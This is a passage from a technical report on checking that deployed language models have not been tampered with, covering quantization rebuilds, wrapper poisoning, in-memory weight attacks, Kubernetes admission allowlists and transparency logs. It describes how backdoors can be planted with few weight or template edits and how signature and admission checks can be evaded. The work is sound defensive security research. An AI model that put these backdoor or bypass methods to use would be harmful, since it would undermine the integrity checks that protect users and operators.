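If a rebuild does not match, the publisher may have cheated or may only have used a different compiler. Liu and Tsai compared tampering with harmless build differences in a 4-bit version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Changing the floating-point setting altered 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very small amounts. Tampering with a weight's 4-bit code moves the weight by at least one full step, and the typical step was about 20 times larger than the typical change from the floating-point setting.

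A verifier can therefore count the weights that changed by more than a set threshold. For one known pair of environments, this test reliably detected randomly placed edits once they affected about 0.02% of the weights in a tensor. A verifier who doesn't know which environment the publisher used has to tolerate more variation. Across the five pairs of environments used to set the threshold, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, or roughly two million, without exceeding the range seen with unaltered weights. Allowing for more environments would let an attacker alter more.

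Tests with random edits also favor the detector, since an attacker would choose which weights to change. Liu and Tsai made small edits to the weights that represent a single word, and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical measures detected the change. The editing method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

Other research also suggests that an attacker can plant a backdoor with few changes. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting one by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the statistical test also depends on how far each weight moves. Still, a verifier who accepts approximate matches cannot assume that a small difference is harmless. Exact re-derivation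 avoids this problem, because a single edit changes the digest.

### Why checking a sample is not enough

Checking only a random sample of the file looks like a cheaper alternative. Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of the file's blocks. One random check misses the tampering with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one altered block is therefore:

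1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the attacker altered one block in a thousand, *f* is 0.001, and a thousand checks have about a 63% chance of finding the tampering. To raise that to 95%, the chance of missing it has to fall to 0.05. This requires *k* to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,994.2, so the verifier needs 2,995 checks.

| Share of blocks altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
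|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 100 out of 27 million | About 809,000 |

The last row shows Liu and Tsai's example of a seven-billion-parameter model divided into blocks of 256 weights. The cryptographic proofs that the sampled blocks belong to the published file would take up 0.2 to 0.65 gigabytes. If the original has only one digest for the whole file, the verifier would also have to download the entire 14-gigabyte original to confirm that the inputs were genuine. In that case, sampling saves little compared with repeating the entire quantization.

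Sampling is least effective when the attacker changes very little. If only one block is altered, you have to check 95% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that each check gives a definite answer, which is not the case when rebuilds can differ even without tampering.

### What exact re-derivation leaves out

Even a perfect rebuild only confirms that the publisher followed a particular procedure with particular inputs.

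| What happened to the compressed Heron | Volunteer's signature | Exact rebuild of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer quantized it honestly | Valid | Matches |
| The volunteer edited weights afterwards | Valid | Does not match |
| The volunteer chose a harmful importance matrix | Valid | Matches, if the rebuild uses the same matrix |
| The laboratory's original was malicious | Valid | Matches |

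The most serious limit is that the original model may itself be malicious, a case Liu and Tsai exclude from their claims. Earlier researchers showed that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until somebody quantizes it. Nobody tampers with the quantization, so the rebuild matches. Tests on the original would not reveal the problem, so the bank needs to test the compressed version it will run. It is less clear how easily an attacker can carry out this attack in practice, because Liu and Tsai did not get it working when they tried the published code on a small model.

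A faithful copy can also be useless. Patodiya tested 305 compressed or full-precision builds of models from Ollama's official library on programming tasks. Seven builds, all low-bit versions of small models, solved at most six of 164 tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched the published files tensor for tensor, so the files were correct results of a poor compression recipe. When Patodiya added an importance matrix to one model's recipe, the model's score at three compression levels rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

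A short functional test would have caught these failures. Patodiya's 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds of generation per file, but none of the registries in the study documented any such test. The screen is meant to find broken models and isn't designed to detect backdoors.

The evidence on re-derivation is also narrow. Liu and Tsai worked with llama.cpp's quantization on CPUs, mostly on models from the Qwen family. Methods that quantize on GPUs may not give identical results each time. For those methods, Liu and Tsai suggest special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, though users would then have to trust the hardware.

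### Templates and tokenizers

A GGUF file holds the model's weights, its chat template and its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. A signature on the whole file covers all three, but a comparison with a rebuilt file may not check the template or the tokenizer. Liu and Tsai compared only the weight tensors, because the quantizing program can write local file paths into the rest of the file. If a volunteer edited Heron's template and left the weights alone, the file would pass that comparison. Liu and Tsai cite two papers from 2026 in which researchers planted backdoors by changing only the template.

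The bank can close this gap by extracting the template and tokenizer settings from the compressed file and comparing them with the ones the laboratory signed. Because the formats differ, comparing digests will not always work, and an engineer may have to confirm that the converted settings are equivalent to the signed ones.

Tokenizer settings can go missing even without an attacker. Patodiya found that 26 of the 305 Ollama builds lacked a setting that controls how the software first divides the text. For one small coding model without it, the software split 6 to 8% of the prompt differently, and even the uncompressed version solved only 16 of 164 tasks. Other models without the setting worked, so it may not be the cause of the low score.

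### Wrapper code and partial signing

Many applications wrap a model in code that builds the prompt and edits the answer before the user sees it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested what an attacker can do by altering this code and a configuration file, without touching the model. Each altered file looked harmless by itself, but together they changed the application's answers. The researchers made visible, harmless changes to the answers, such as adding a banner. An attacker could presumably use the same method to reorder recommendations or remove a warning.

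The experiments tested fifteen language and vision-language models. When a signature covered the model but not the wrapper and configuration, the altered output still appeared in roughly three-quarters or more of cases. The exact rate deserves little weight, because a signature on other files has no obvious way to change what the wrapper does. The paper attributes failures to factors such as how the output was displayed and parsed. The test did clearly show that checking the weights does not stop the wrapper from running.

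According to the paper, the attack fails if the developer signs the entire bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, and the user verifies all of it when the model runs. OMS can already cover such a bundle, but every edit to a wrapper or template requires a new signature.

The bank also has to specify whose signature it accepts. In the paper's scenario, a malicious developer adds altered files to a genuine model and uploads it again, and that developer could sign the whole bundle too. If the wrapper doesn't come from the laboratory, the bank's own reviewers can read it and then sign it.

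### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior, for example to make it better at legal questions. The serving software can load it separately and combine it with the base model. If the bank runs Heron with an adapter from another publisher, the laboratory's signature on Heron is still valid, but it does not cover the combined model.

There is little direct evidence on attacks through unsigned adapters. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn more generally, in guidance reported by Help Net Security, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance. They advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing its behavior, and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. To apply this advice to adapters, the bank could approve each pair of base model and adapter by digest and test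 the two together.

### Changes after the check

An attacker may change the files after the signature check but before the serving software loads them. To prevent this, the bank can make the storage read-only or compute the digests from the same bytes it loads into memory.

Changing a model's weights after they are loaded into memory doesn't alter the signed files, so checking the signature again won't reveal the change. In *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026), the security company Stealthium describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in the memory of a graphics processor and corrupted its answers. Stealthium, which sells monitoring for graphics processors, argues that security tools focused on the main processor miss this kind of attack.

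In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack through the hardware that manages a server. NVIDIA took part, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The attacker needs access to one of two components that sit beside the main processor: a data processing unit (a chip that helps to run a data center) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that administrators use to control a server remotely).

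An attacker can use the data processing unit to read and change the server's memory, including the model's weights. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the attack takes less than a minute. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital.

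Some changes could be harder to notice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a report by Eclypsium that gives the example of a coding model that becomes more likely to choose an unsafe software component. Someone reading one such suggestion could not easily tell it from an ordinary mistake.

To carry out the attack, an intruder generally has to be on a network that reaches the management hardware, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA said that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block them. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one said the attack was fundamentally the same as others that access memory directly. Scripps News does not report any use of the method against a real service.

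However, an attacker could realistically get in through the management hardware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the software of such controllers and built nine working exploits. These controllers stay active even when the server is off, and an intruder who controls one may gain lasting access to many machines.

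An attacker can also divide a backdoor between the model and the chip. Researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida changed the weights of at most three neurons in an image classifier, so that images containing a trigger produced unusually high values inside the model. A malicious circuit in the chip detected those values and forced the wrong answer. The simplest version of the attack made the classifier mislabel every triggered image, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026). On a chip without the circuit, the same model mislabeled less than 1% of them, and two tools for finding tampered models detected nothing. The attack requires control over both the model and the design or manufacture of a custom chip, so it mainly concerns phones, cars and similar devices.

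If the bank suspects that somebody has altered Heron in memory, it can restore the original weights by restarting the model from verified files. But an intruder in the management controller would still be there and could alter the weights again. The bank also cannot rely on a verifier that runs on the same server, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's memory may be able to rewrite the verifier's too. It is safer to move Heron to a different machine and inspect the first one's firmware before using it again.

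## How do deployment allowlists decide, and how do they fail?

A service enforces a deployment allowlist by checking each request to run a model against the operator's rules. Most failures leave the cryptography intact and happen because someone changes the rules, the rules accept more than the operator intended, or the model reaches the server by a route the service does not check.

### One request, step by step

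Kubernetes does not check where software comes from unless the operator adds a tool that does. It downloads and runs a container image from whatever address it is given, regardless of who built the image, according to Block's *kube policies binauthz closing the supply chain gap in kubernetes*.

Suppose the bank has tested Heron, packaged its three files as a container image, signed the image and stored it in the bank's own registry. An engineer now asks the cluster to run it:

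1. The engineer sends the cluster a request for a Pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts. The request lists the images to use, including the one that holds Heron.
2. The cluster's API server, which receives all such requests, pauses this one and forwards it to the admission service. As Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains, requests to create, update or delete something can all trigger this step if they match criteria that the operator has set.
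3. The admission service finds the policies that apply to the images.
4. It fetches the signatures and attestations for each image, usually from the registry that stores the image.
5. It verifies them, compares them with the policies, and tells the API server to allow or reject the request.
6. If the answer is yes, the machine that will run Heron downloads the image and starts the Pod.

The admission service verifies a signature on a digest without reading Heron's weights, so it relies on the machine in the last step to accept only files with that digest.

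### What the common tools can match on

Three common tools for enforcing deployment allowlists are Sigstore's policy-controller, Kyverno and Google's Binary Authorization. All three were designed for container images, so they can check a model only if it is packaged as one. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* and Google Cloud's *Key concepts* describe how each tool's rules work.

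| Tool | What a rule can match on | A detail that operators may miss |
|---|---|---|
| policy-controller | Image name or digest, public key, signer identity and issuer, content of attestations | By default, it checks only the parts of a cluster that have opted in |
| Kyverno | Image name or digest, public key, signer identity and issuer, content of attestations | It finds images in Pods automatically, but other kinds of request need an extra expression |
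| Binary Authorization | Image name, and attestations from approved signers | Each Google Cloud project has one policy, which includes a list of exempt images |

In plain pseudocode, the bank's policy for models could look like this:

```
for each model image in the request:
    require: the image comes from the bank's model registry
    require: its digest is on the approved list
    require: a valid signature
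        from the bank's model-review workflow, main branch
        with the bank's identity service as issuer
    require: a signed bill of materials
        in which every model has an allowed license

if any requirement fails or cannot be checked: reject
otherwise: allow
```

The last requirement concerns an AI bill of materials, an attestation that lists a model's components and their licenses. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built a similar policy with Kyverno for a cluster with no internet connection. The cluster rejected a model despite its valid signature from the trusted key, because the model's bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL and the site allowed only the Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses.

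Such a rule catches honest mistakes, such as a license that changed between two releases. It is weaker against someone who steals the signing key, because Mikhalev's policy accepts the same key for the model and the bill of materials, so the thief can declare any license. The published rule also passes if only one model in the bill has an allowed license. If the bank runs Heron with an adapter, it should require an allowed license for both, as the pseudocode does.

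### Someone edits the list

Many operators keep their policies in a Git repository, and an automated job copies each change to the cluster. An attacker with write access to that repository can approve a bad model without touching the registry or stealing a signing key.

An attacker can get an altered Heron accepted with a very small edit to the allowlist. In policy-controller, an image has to satisfy every policy that matches it, but one approved signer is enough to satisfy a policy. Adding a new policy for Heron can only make the rules stricter, so the attacker would instead add a signer to the existing policy. The cluster would then accept an altered Heron with that signer's signature. One more signer is easy to overlook in a long file.

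The bank can require a second person to approve policy changes, and it can set up an alert for any change that adds a signer or an exemption. It also has to protect the policies in the cluster, since an attacker with administrator access there can change them without touching the repository. A scheduled comparison of the cluster's policies with the repository's would reveal the difference, provided it runs outside the cluster.

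### Tags and patterns that match too much

If an allowlist entry contains a movable tag, such as "heron:v1", policy-controller looks up the digest behind the tag when it checks a request, and Kyverno rewrites the admitted Pod to use the digest. This ensures that the machine runs the image the service checked, but not that the bank's reviewers tested that image. If an attacker moves the tag before the next request, the service will check the image the attacker chose instead.

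Even when a signature is required, an attacker can substitute an older version of Heron that the bank signed. Mikhalev's policy has this gap because it requires every request to specify a digest but accepts any digest whose image the operator has signed. To close the gap, the operator has to list the approved digests in the policy and remove old ones.

Even an identity pattern limited to one company can be too broad. A sample in Sigstore's documentation appears intended to accept any workflow in any of a company's GitHub repositories. Under such a rule, an attacker who took over a neglected test repository could sign a model that the production cluster would accept.

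The sample also wrongly uses asterisks to mean "any text". The field takes regular expressions, in which an asterisk means that the preceding character may repeat, so the pattern would not match an ordinary workflow. An operator who copied it would find good images rejected and might loosen the pattern until everything passed.

Chainguard's *Example Policies* includes a much narrower rule that accepts one image digest if the signature comes from one GitHub workflow on the main branch. Operators should test any pattern they choose with identities it should reject as well as ones it should accept.

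### Exemptions and emergency overrides

Some legitimate images have no signatures, so the tools let operators make exceptions. Policy-controller has an entry type that passes images without checking for a signature, and one sample applies it to everything under a particular registry path. Anyone who can upload to such a path can then get an unsigned image into the cluster. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization has an exempt list and a dry-run mode for testing a policy before enforcing it. If operators leave dry-run mode on, the tool logs violations but doesn't block any images.

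Exceptions tend to accumulate because removing one might break a service, while keeping it causes no visible problem. The bank can give every exception an owner and an expiry date, and limit it to a digest where possible.

An allowlist can also have gaps from the start. Policy-controller checks only namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that carry a particular label, so a new namespace goes unchecked until someone labels it. Operators can reverse this default so that every namespace is checked unless they exclude it. Sigstore warns that this change can cause trouble in system namespaces, and suggests issuing warnings before rejecting anything.

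An emergency override lets engineers deploy software that the policy would reject, for example to repair a failing service. In Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the user gets a blocked Pod running by adding a label to its specification and deploying it again. Unless another rule restricts the label, anyone who can create Pods can presumably use it, including a thief with a stolen cluster token. The bank should limit who may set the label and investigate every use. Google's continuous validation feature, which periodically rechecks the images in running Pods, could help find software left running after the emergency.

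### When the checking service is down

Operators also have to decide what happens when the admission service does not respond. Kubernetes can reject the request (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open). Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* points out that a rule to deny unsigned images also needs the fail-closed setting. If the service fails open, an attacker who can submit requests can get an unsigned image past the check by crashing or overloading the service first.

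Operators cannot assume that an admission check fails closed, meaning that it blocks requests when the check itself cannot run. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the number of running Pods to demand, sets its check to fail open by default, according to *Admission Webhooks* in its version 2.13 documentation. KEDA's check does not verify signatures, but an operator who copied its settings for a signature check would make that check fail open too.

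Failing closed is also risky. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* recounts an outage, first described by the company Jetstack, in which a cluster's admission service stopped responding. The cluster then rejected every change the service was supposed to check, including those needed to restart the service.

The bank can make this less likely by running several copies of the service on different machines. It can also exclude the service's own namespace from the check, so that Kubernetes can always restart the service. Images in that namespace run unchecked, so very few people should be able to deploy there.

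### Bugs in the verifiers

A service that is running normally can still approve the wrong image. OSV's *CVE-2025-29778* (2025) describes a bug in Kyverno that made it ignore patterns for the signer's identity and issuer when it verified keyless signatures. A cluster would therefore admit an image signed by someone the operator's pattern excluded. The record lists versions 1.13.0 to 1.13.5 as affected.

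A bug in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and verifying container images, weakened its check of the transparency log. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains that Cosign could accept a signature accompanied by a log entry for something unrelated. An attacker still needed a stolen key or identity, but could use it without creating a log entry that the owner might notice. Cosign's developers had fixed this bug before, but a later rewrite of the code reintroduced it.

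Another bug was in sigstore-go, a library that lets programs require proof from several logs so that an attacker who controls only one cannot pass the check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), the library counted entries without checking that they came from different logs, so one compromised log could supply all the required entries.

An admission service is also a target, because it can approve or change requests across the cluster. In January 2026, *Kyverno Security Advisory* (Bugwadia, 2026) announced fixes for one critical and one high-severity vulnerability that affected all versions of Kyverno. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

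Besides installing updates promptly, operators can keep testing the verifier with images it should reject. Mikhalev sends seven test Pods through the policy every day and after every change. The cluster must admit one and reject the other six, each for the right reason. One of the six contains a model signed with a key the site does not trust. A similar Pod with a keyless signature from the wrong identity would have exposed the 2025 Kyverno bug. The two log bugs would be harder to find this way, because the tester would have to construct a false log record.

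### Models that arrive after the check

None of these remedies help if the model arrives after the admission decision, as it usually does in KServe. In the July 2026 study, Kliukovkin compared this way of delivering the model with three others. In two of the four, the request identifies the model in a form that lets an admission policy tie its decision to the files that will arrive.

Kliukovkin measured three of the routes on a single cloud machine that also held the registry and the storage, so network delays did not affect the comparison. The test files contained random data and a tiny working model, and were 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes. The largest matched the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The table shows the median time from request to first prediction over five runs with the largest file.

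| How the model arrives | Can an admission policy cover the files? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe's helper downloads files from storage | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |
| KServe's helper downloads a model image | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| A model image runs beside the serving program | Yes | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Kubernetes mounts a model image as a read-only volume | Yes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |

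The two routes that a policy can cover took twice as long as KServe's helper for the first start, because the machine writes the image to disk and then unpacks it in a second pass. After that, the model stays on the disk, whereas the helper downloads it again for every new Pod. Over two starts on the same machine, the volume route takes slightly less time in total than the helper. The bank can have both the admission check and faster starts if it often restarts Heron or adds copies of it.

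The absolute times depend on the test machine's disk and exclude the time to load a large model onto graphics processors. Kliukovkin also wrote KServe's code for the volume route, but published the test program and all the data so others can repeat the measurements.

To move to the volume route, the bank has to package each model as an image and run a recent version of Kubernetes. It also has to make sure its policy covers volumes, since Kliukovkin reported that Kyverno and policy-controller needed custom configuration to find images mounted this way. Mikhalev's November policy includes such a rule for Kyverno.

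Signature checks at the serving end were still manual for models that stay in ordinary storage, and an admission service cannot fully replace them. The service could look up a model's current digest before approving the request, but the files might change before the helper downloads them. Kliukovkin therefore proposed that the helper check the digest and signature itself. The KServe community was still reviewing the design in July.

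In the proposal's strict mode, any error stops the model from starting, including a missing signature or a verifier crash. A second mode issues a warning and starts the model anyway. It is meant only for temporary use while operators introduce signatures, and Kliukovkin cautions that it offers no protection.

The helper would compute the digest during the download to avoid the delay of a second pass. The check happens only when the Pod starts, so if the serving program crashes and restarts inside the same Pod, it reloads the files without a new check.

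### Checking a large model every time it loads

Hashing during the download doesn't help when the model is already on the machine. If a restart takes 12 seconds but an ordinary processor then needs several minutes to hash the weights, operators may be tempted to skip the check.

Sentry, the verifier that Gan and Ghodsi built for graphics processors, shortens this delay by computing the digest after the weights are in the graphics processor's memory. Its largest speedup, 269-fold, was for SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. For SHA-256, the default in OMS, the speedup on the same graphics card was at most about 30-fold, because modern processors have special instructions for computing SHA-256. Signing took about 9 milliseconds, so hashing accounts for nearly all the time.

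Sentry's fastest design reads the weights where they already are in memory, and used an extra 54 megabytes for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copies all the weights into one continuous block, which took an extra 8.6 gigabytes, as much as the model itself.

GPT2-XL was the largest model in the tests, so the results are weak evidence about models with 70 billion parameters. Sentry also covers only the weights, so the bank would still need a separate check for Heron's chat template and configuration. The laboratory would have to sign digests computed with Sentry's method.

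Spoczynski and Melara (2025) focus on larger models in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They estimate that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a graphics processor. They also estimate that a company with 10,000 model variants, averaging 50 gigabytes each, would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another on an ordinary processor. These estimates are rough, and Sentry's timings for named models are firmer evidence.

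Checking the weights on the graphics processor that will run them leaves an attacker less time to change them between the check and their use. This helps less when a model does not fit into the processor's memory. For such models, Spoczynski and Melara propose loading one piece, hashing it, freeing the memory and continuing with the next. The weights then have to be loaded again to run the model, and an attacker could alter them in between. Their design also depends on future hardware to prove that nobody has tampered with the checking program.

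### Using the list to block a good model

An attacker who controls the allowlist can also stop a good model such as Heron from running by removing its digest. Policy-controller requires an image to satisfy every policy that matches it. The attacker can therefore add one policy that matches all images but that no image can satisfy, and the cluster will reject every image it checks.

If the check fails closed, an attacker without access to the list can get a similar result by damaging Heron's files or deleting its signature. Kliukovkin accepts this risk in the KServe proposal, arguing that an outage is better than serving unverified weights.

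The outage may not begin right away, because the admission check applies to new Pods. Suppose the attacker removes Heron's digest while several copies are running:

| What happens next | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | The running copies keep answering |
| The serving program crashes inside its Pod | It restarts without a new admission check |
| A machine fails and Kubernetes creates a replacement Pod | The cluster rejects the new Pod |
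| Demand rises and the bank needs more copies | The cluster rejects the new Pods |
| An engineer uses the emergency override | Heron starts, but without the policy's protection |

The bank might therefore not notice the attack until long after the edit, at its busiest hour or after a hardware failure. An alert on policy changes would give the bank time to restore the entry while the old copies are still running.

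During an outage, engineers are under pressure to use the override or turn off enforcement. An attacker could move Heron's tag to an altered version, then cause an outage to create that pressure. A safer emergency procedure would admit only a version that the bank has already run in production, identified by its digest. The bank should keep that digest, a copy of the files and the last working policy where people who can edit the live list cannot change them.

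## How do operators check whether trust records were altered?

Operators compare the current records with copies that an intruder could not have changed. A transparency log makes this easy for public signatures, because one short hash is computed from every entry in the log. For stored files, allowlists and account permissions, operators have to keep their own copies and explain every difference.

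### How a log proves that it contains an entry

Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Suppose the log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the laboratory's signature on Heron is entry 2. Each label in the diagram shows which entries a hash covers.

```
                 0–7 (root)
              /              \
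          0–3                  4–7
         /   \                /   \
      0–1     2–3          4–5     6–7
      / \     / \          / \     / \
     0   1   2   3        4   5   6   7
```

Changing entry 2 changes the hashes covering entries 2–3 and 0–3, and therefore the root hash. The log regularly signs a checkpoint, which consists of its root hash and number of entries. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a checkpoint as a description of the log's complete state at some time.

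The bank can confirm that a checkpoint covers Heron's signature without downloading the other seven entries. It needs an inclusion proof, which Dahlberg, in *Transparency log verification algorithms*, describes as the minimum number of hashes needed to recompute the root. Here the minimum is three: the hashes for 3, 0–1 and 4–7. The bank's verifier uses them in order:

1. Hash entry 2 and combine the result with the hash for 3. This gives 2–3.
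2. Combine 2–3 with the hash for 0–1. This gives 0–3.
3. Combine 0–3 with the hash for 4–7. This gives the root.

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, Heron's signature is in the log.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, according to the documentation of Quipu-Log, a program for keeping such logs. A billion entries need about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

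In some newer logs, the client assembles the proof itself. These logs publish the tree in fixed blocks called tiles, and the client fetches the ones it needs, as transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains. A published tile never changes, so ordinary web caches can store and serve it.

### How a log proves that nobody rewrote it

An inclusion proof shows that an entry was in the log at one moment. To check whether anyone has edited or removed entries since then, a monitor needs an older checkpoint and a consistency proof, which shows that the new log starts with all the old log's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

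Suppose a monitor saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The proof consists of the hashes for 0–3, 4–5 and 6–7. The monitor uses them to compute both roots:

- Old root: combine 0–3 with 4–5.
- New root: combine 4–5 with 6–7, then combine 0–3 with the result.

If both results match the signed checkpoints, the first six entries are unchanged. If someone had altered entry 2 between the two checkpoints, the hash for entries 0–3 would be different in the new tree, so no single value for it could produce both roots.

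The check reveals tampering but does not prevent it, and it works only if someone has kept the old checkpoint outside the log operator's control.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator can pass both kinds of check by keeping two logs, a tactic called a split view. *Gyokuro* (2026) gives the example of an operator who shows users a log containing a malicious certificate and shows monitors another log without it. Users believe the certificate is open to public scrutiny, but the monitors never see it.

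An attacker who controlled the log could do the same to Heron, showing the bank an entry for a malicious signature in the laboratory's name and showing the laboratory a version without it. Each version would be consistent with its own earlier checkpoints, so the bank and the laboratory could discover the attack only by comparing checkpoints with each other.

Existing systems make this comparison either through a trusted bulletin board that everyone can read or through gossip, in which participants pass checkpoints to one another. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using contacts that already exist, such as those between software publishers, vendors and users. All these methods guarantee only that honest participants will eventually detect a split view, so the bank might load a bad model before then.

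Gossip also has limits after detection. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of logs for website certificates, found that a monitor can detect a split view if clients share their checkpoints with it. But this sharing did not guarantee accountability for a rogue certificate when the log itself was untrustworthy.

Witnesses can expose the problem earlier. A witness is an independent service that stores the last checkpoint it saw, checks that the next one is consistent with it, and then signs the new one. A verifier can reject any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed. Sigsum (2022), a project that builds transparency logs, notes that this protects even offline verifiers, because the log distributes the witnesses' signatures along with its own.

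The number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Let *n* be the number of witnesses, *m* the number of signatures required and *f* the number of dishonest witnesses. A dishonest witness can sign both versions of the log, whereas an honest one signs only the version it has been following. To get both versions accepted, the attacker needs 2(*m* − *f*) honest signatures, but there are only *n* − *f* honest witnesses. The attack therefore fails if:

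2(*m* − *f*) > *n* − *f*, which simplifies to 2*m* > *n* + *f*

With five witnesses and three required signatures, a single dishonest witness makes a split view possible. Requiring four signatures protects against two dishonest witnesses, but verification then stops if any two witnesses are offline.

In 2022, Sigsum noted that Rekor had no gossip mechanism and that Sigstore proposed using several complete logs instead. Sigsum objected that logs are more expensive to run than witnesses and that signers would have to monitor every log. Verifiers must also count the logs correctly, and a bug in sigstore-go prevented them from doing so.

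### Who watches Rekor?

A correctly operating log will still record a signature made with a stolen identity. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that the log loses much of its security benefit if nobody monitors new entries. The laboratory has to monitor the entries for Heron itself, because nobody else knows which signatures it meant to make. Sigstore's on-call team for the public Rekor service has no list of the laboratory's planned releases.

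The main tool is rekor-monitor, which saves a checkpoint, requests a consistency proof at the next run, and searches new entries for the identities or keys its user has listed. The sample setup in Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* runs every hour on GitHub Actions and can report matches by opening a GitHub issue. The tool can also search the public log of certificates issued by Fulcio, which could reveal a certificate that a thief obtained even if the signature made with it never reached Rekor.

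Suppose the laboratory's monitor finds three new entries:

| Signer in the log entry | Root digest | Matching release | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's release workflow | c63b | Heron 1.0 | None needed |
| Heron's release workflow | 71fe | None | Suspend releases and investigate the job |
| A workflow in an old test repository | 8d26 | None | Find out who ran it and why |

The monitor should search for more identities than the bank's verifier accepts. A broad pattern in a verifier can let a bad model through, but in a monitor it only produces an extra alert. The last entry in the table would fail the bank's identity check, but it may be the first sign that someone has broken into the laboratory's GitHub organization.

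An hourly search may still be too slow to protect early downloaders. The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026, for example, were available for about 40 minutes. Running the monitor only inside the GitHub organization it watches is also risky, because an intruder with administrator access could switch it off or close its alerts. Running a second copy elsewhere avoids this risk.

Trail of Bits prepared rekor-monitor for production use, including adding support for a new version of Rekor. In December 2025, the company still described a hosted service where publishers could sign up for alerts as a next step. The Go programming language, which has its own public log of package digests, already had such a service, called GopherWatch.

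Publishers can also use Rekor Sidekick, a tool listed in Open Policy Agent's *Rekor transparency log monitoring and alerting* that forwards log entries matching rules its user has written. Red Hat offers rekor-monitor for companies that run a private Sigstore service. OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* describes a copy of Rekor that researchers can query, but OpenSSF advises software producers to monitor the log itself.

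There is little evidence on how often publishers use any of these tools. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore. Eight used Rekor, and the interviewees hardly mentioned monitoring or witnesses. The interviews were open-ended, so some teams may have monitored the log without mentioning it. But the researchers recruited largely through people close to these projects, so their interviewees were probably more likely than most practitioners to monitor it. The study covered software in general, and its sample is too small to estimate how common monitoring is.

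### What a full audit compares

A log covers only the signatures submitted to it, so an operator also has to check the files, the publishing history, the rules and the credentials, both at regular intervals and after a suspected break-in.

| Check | What to compare | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stored digests | Current files and names with a separately stored list | Someone replaced a file or repointed a name |
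| Publications | Every published version with an authorized build | Someone published outside the normal process |
| Policy and membership | Current rules, members and permissions with the last approved ones | Someone changed what the system accepts or who can change it |
| Credentials | Every recorded use of an affected credential with its normal work | Someone else used it |

The bank should compute Heron's digests from the files themselves and compare them with a list that nobody can change from the registry. The list should also record which digest each name and tag pointed to. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) reports that in March 2026, attackers repointed 76 of the 77 version tags of an add-on that runs the Trivy security scanner in build jobs. Anyone with a saved list of tags and digests could have spotted the change in seconds.

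Operators' download tools may not check for tampering. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code added to legitimate packages by a compromised repository. Fewer than half used lockfiles (records of the exact versions to install) that checked for tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. These tools handle software packages, but the machines that load models depend on them too.

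A check of published versions should start from the registry's list of versions rather than the list of builds, because a version uploaded with a stolen token has no build. For each version of Heron, the laboratory looks up the run named in the provenance, the source revision and the person who approved the release. It also confirms that the run succeeded, since a version published from a failed run is a warning sign, and compares the digest the build produced with the one in the registry.

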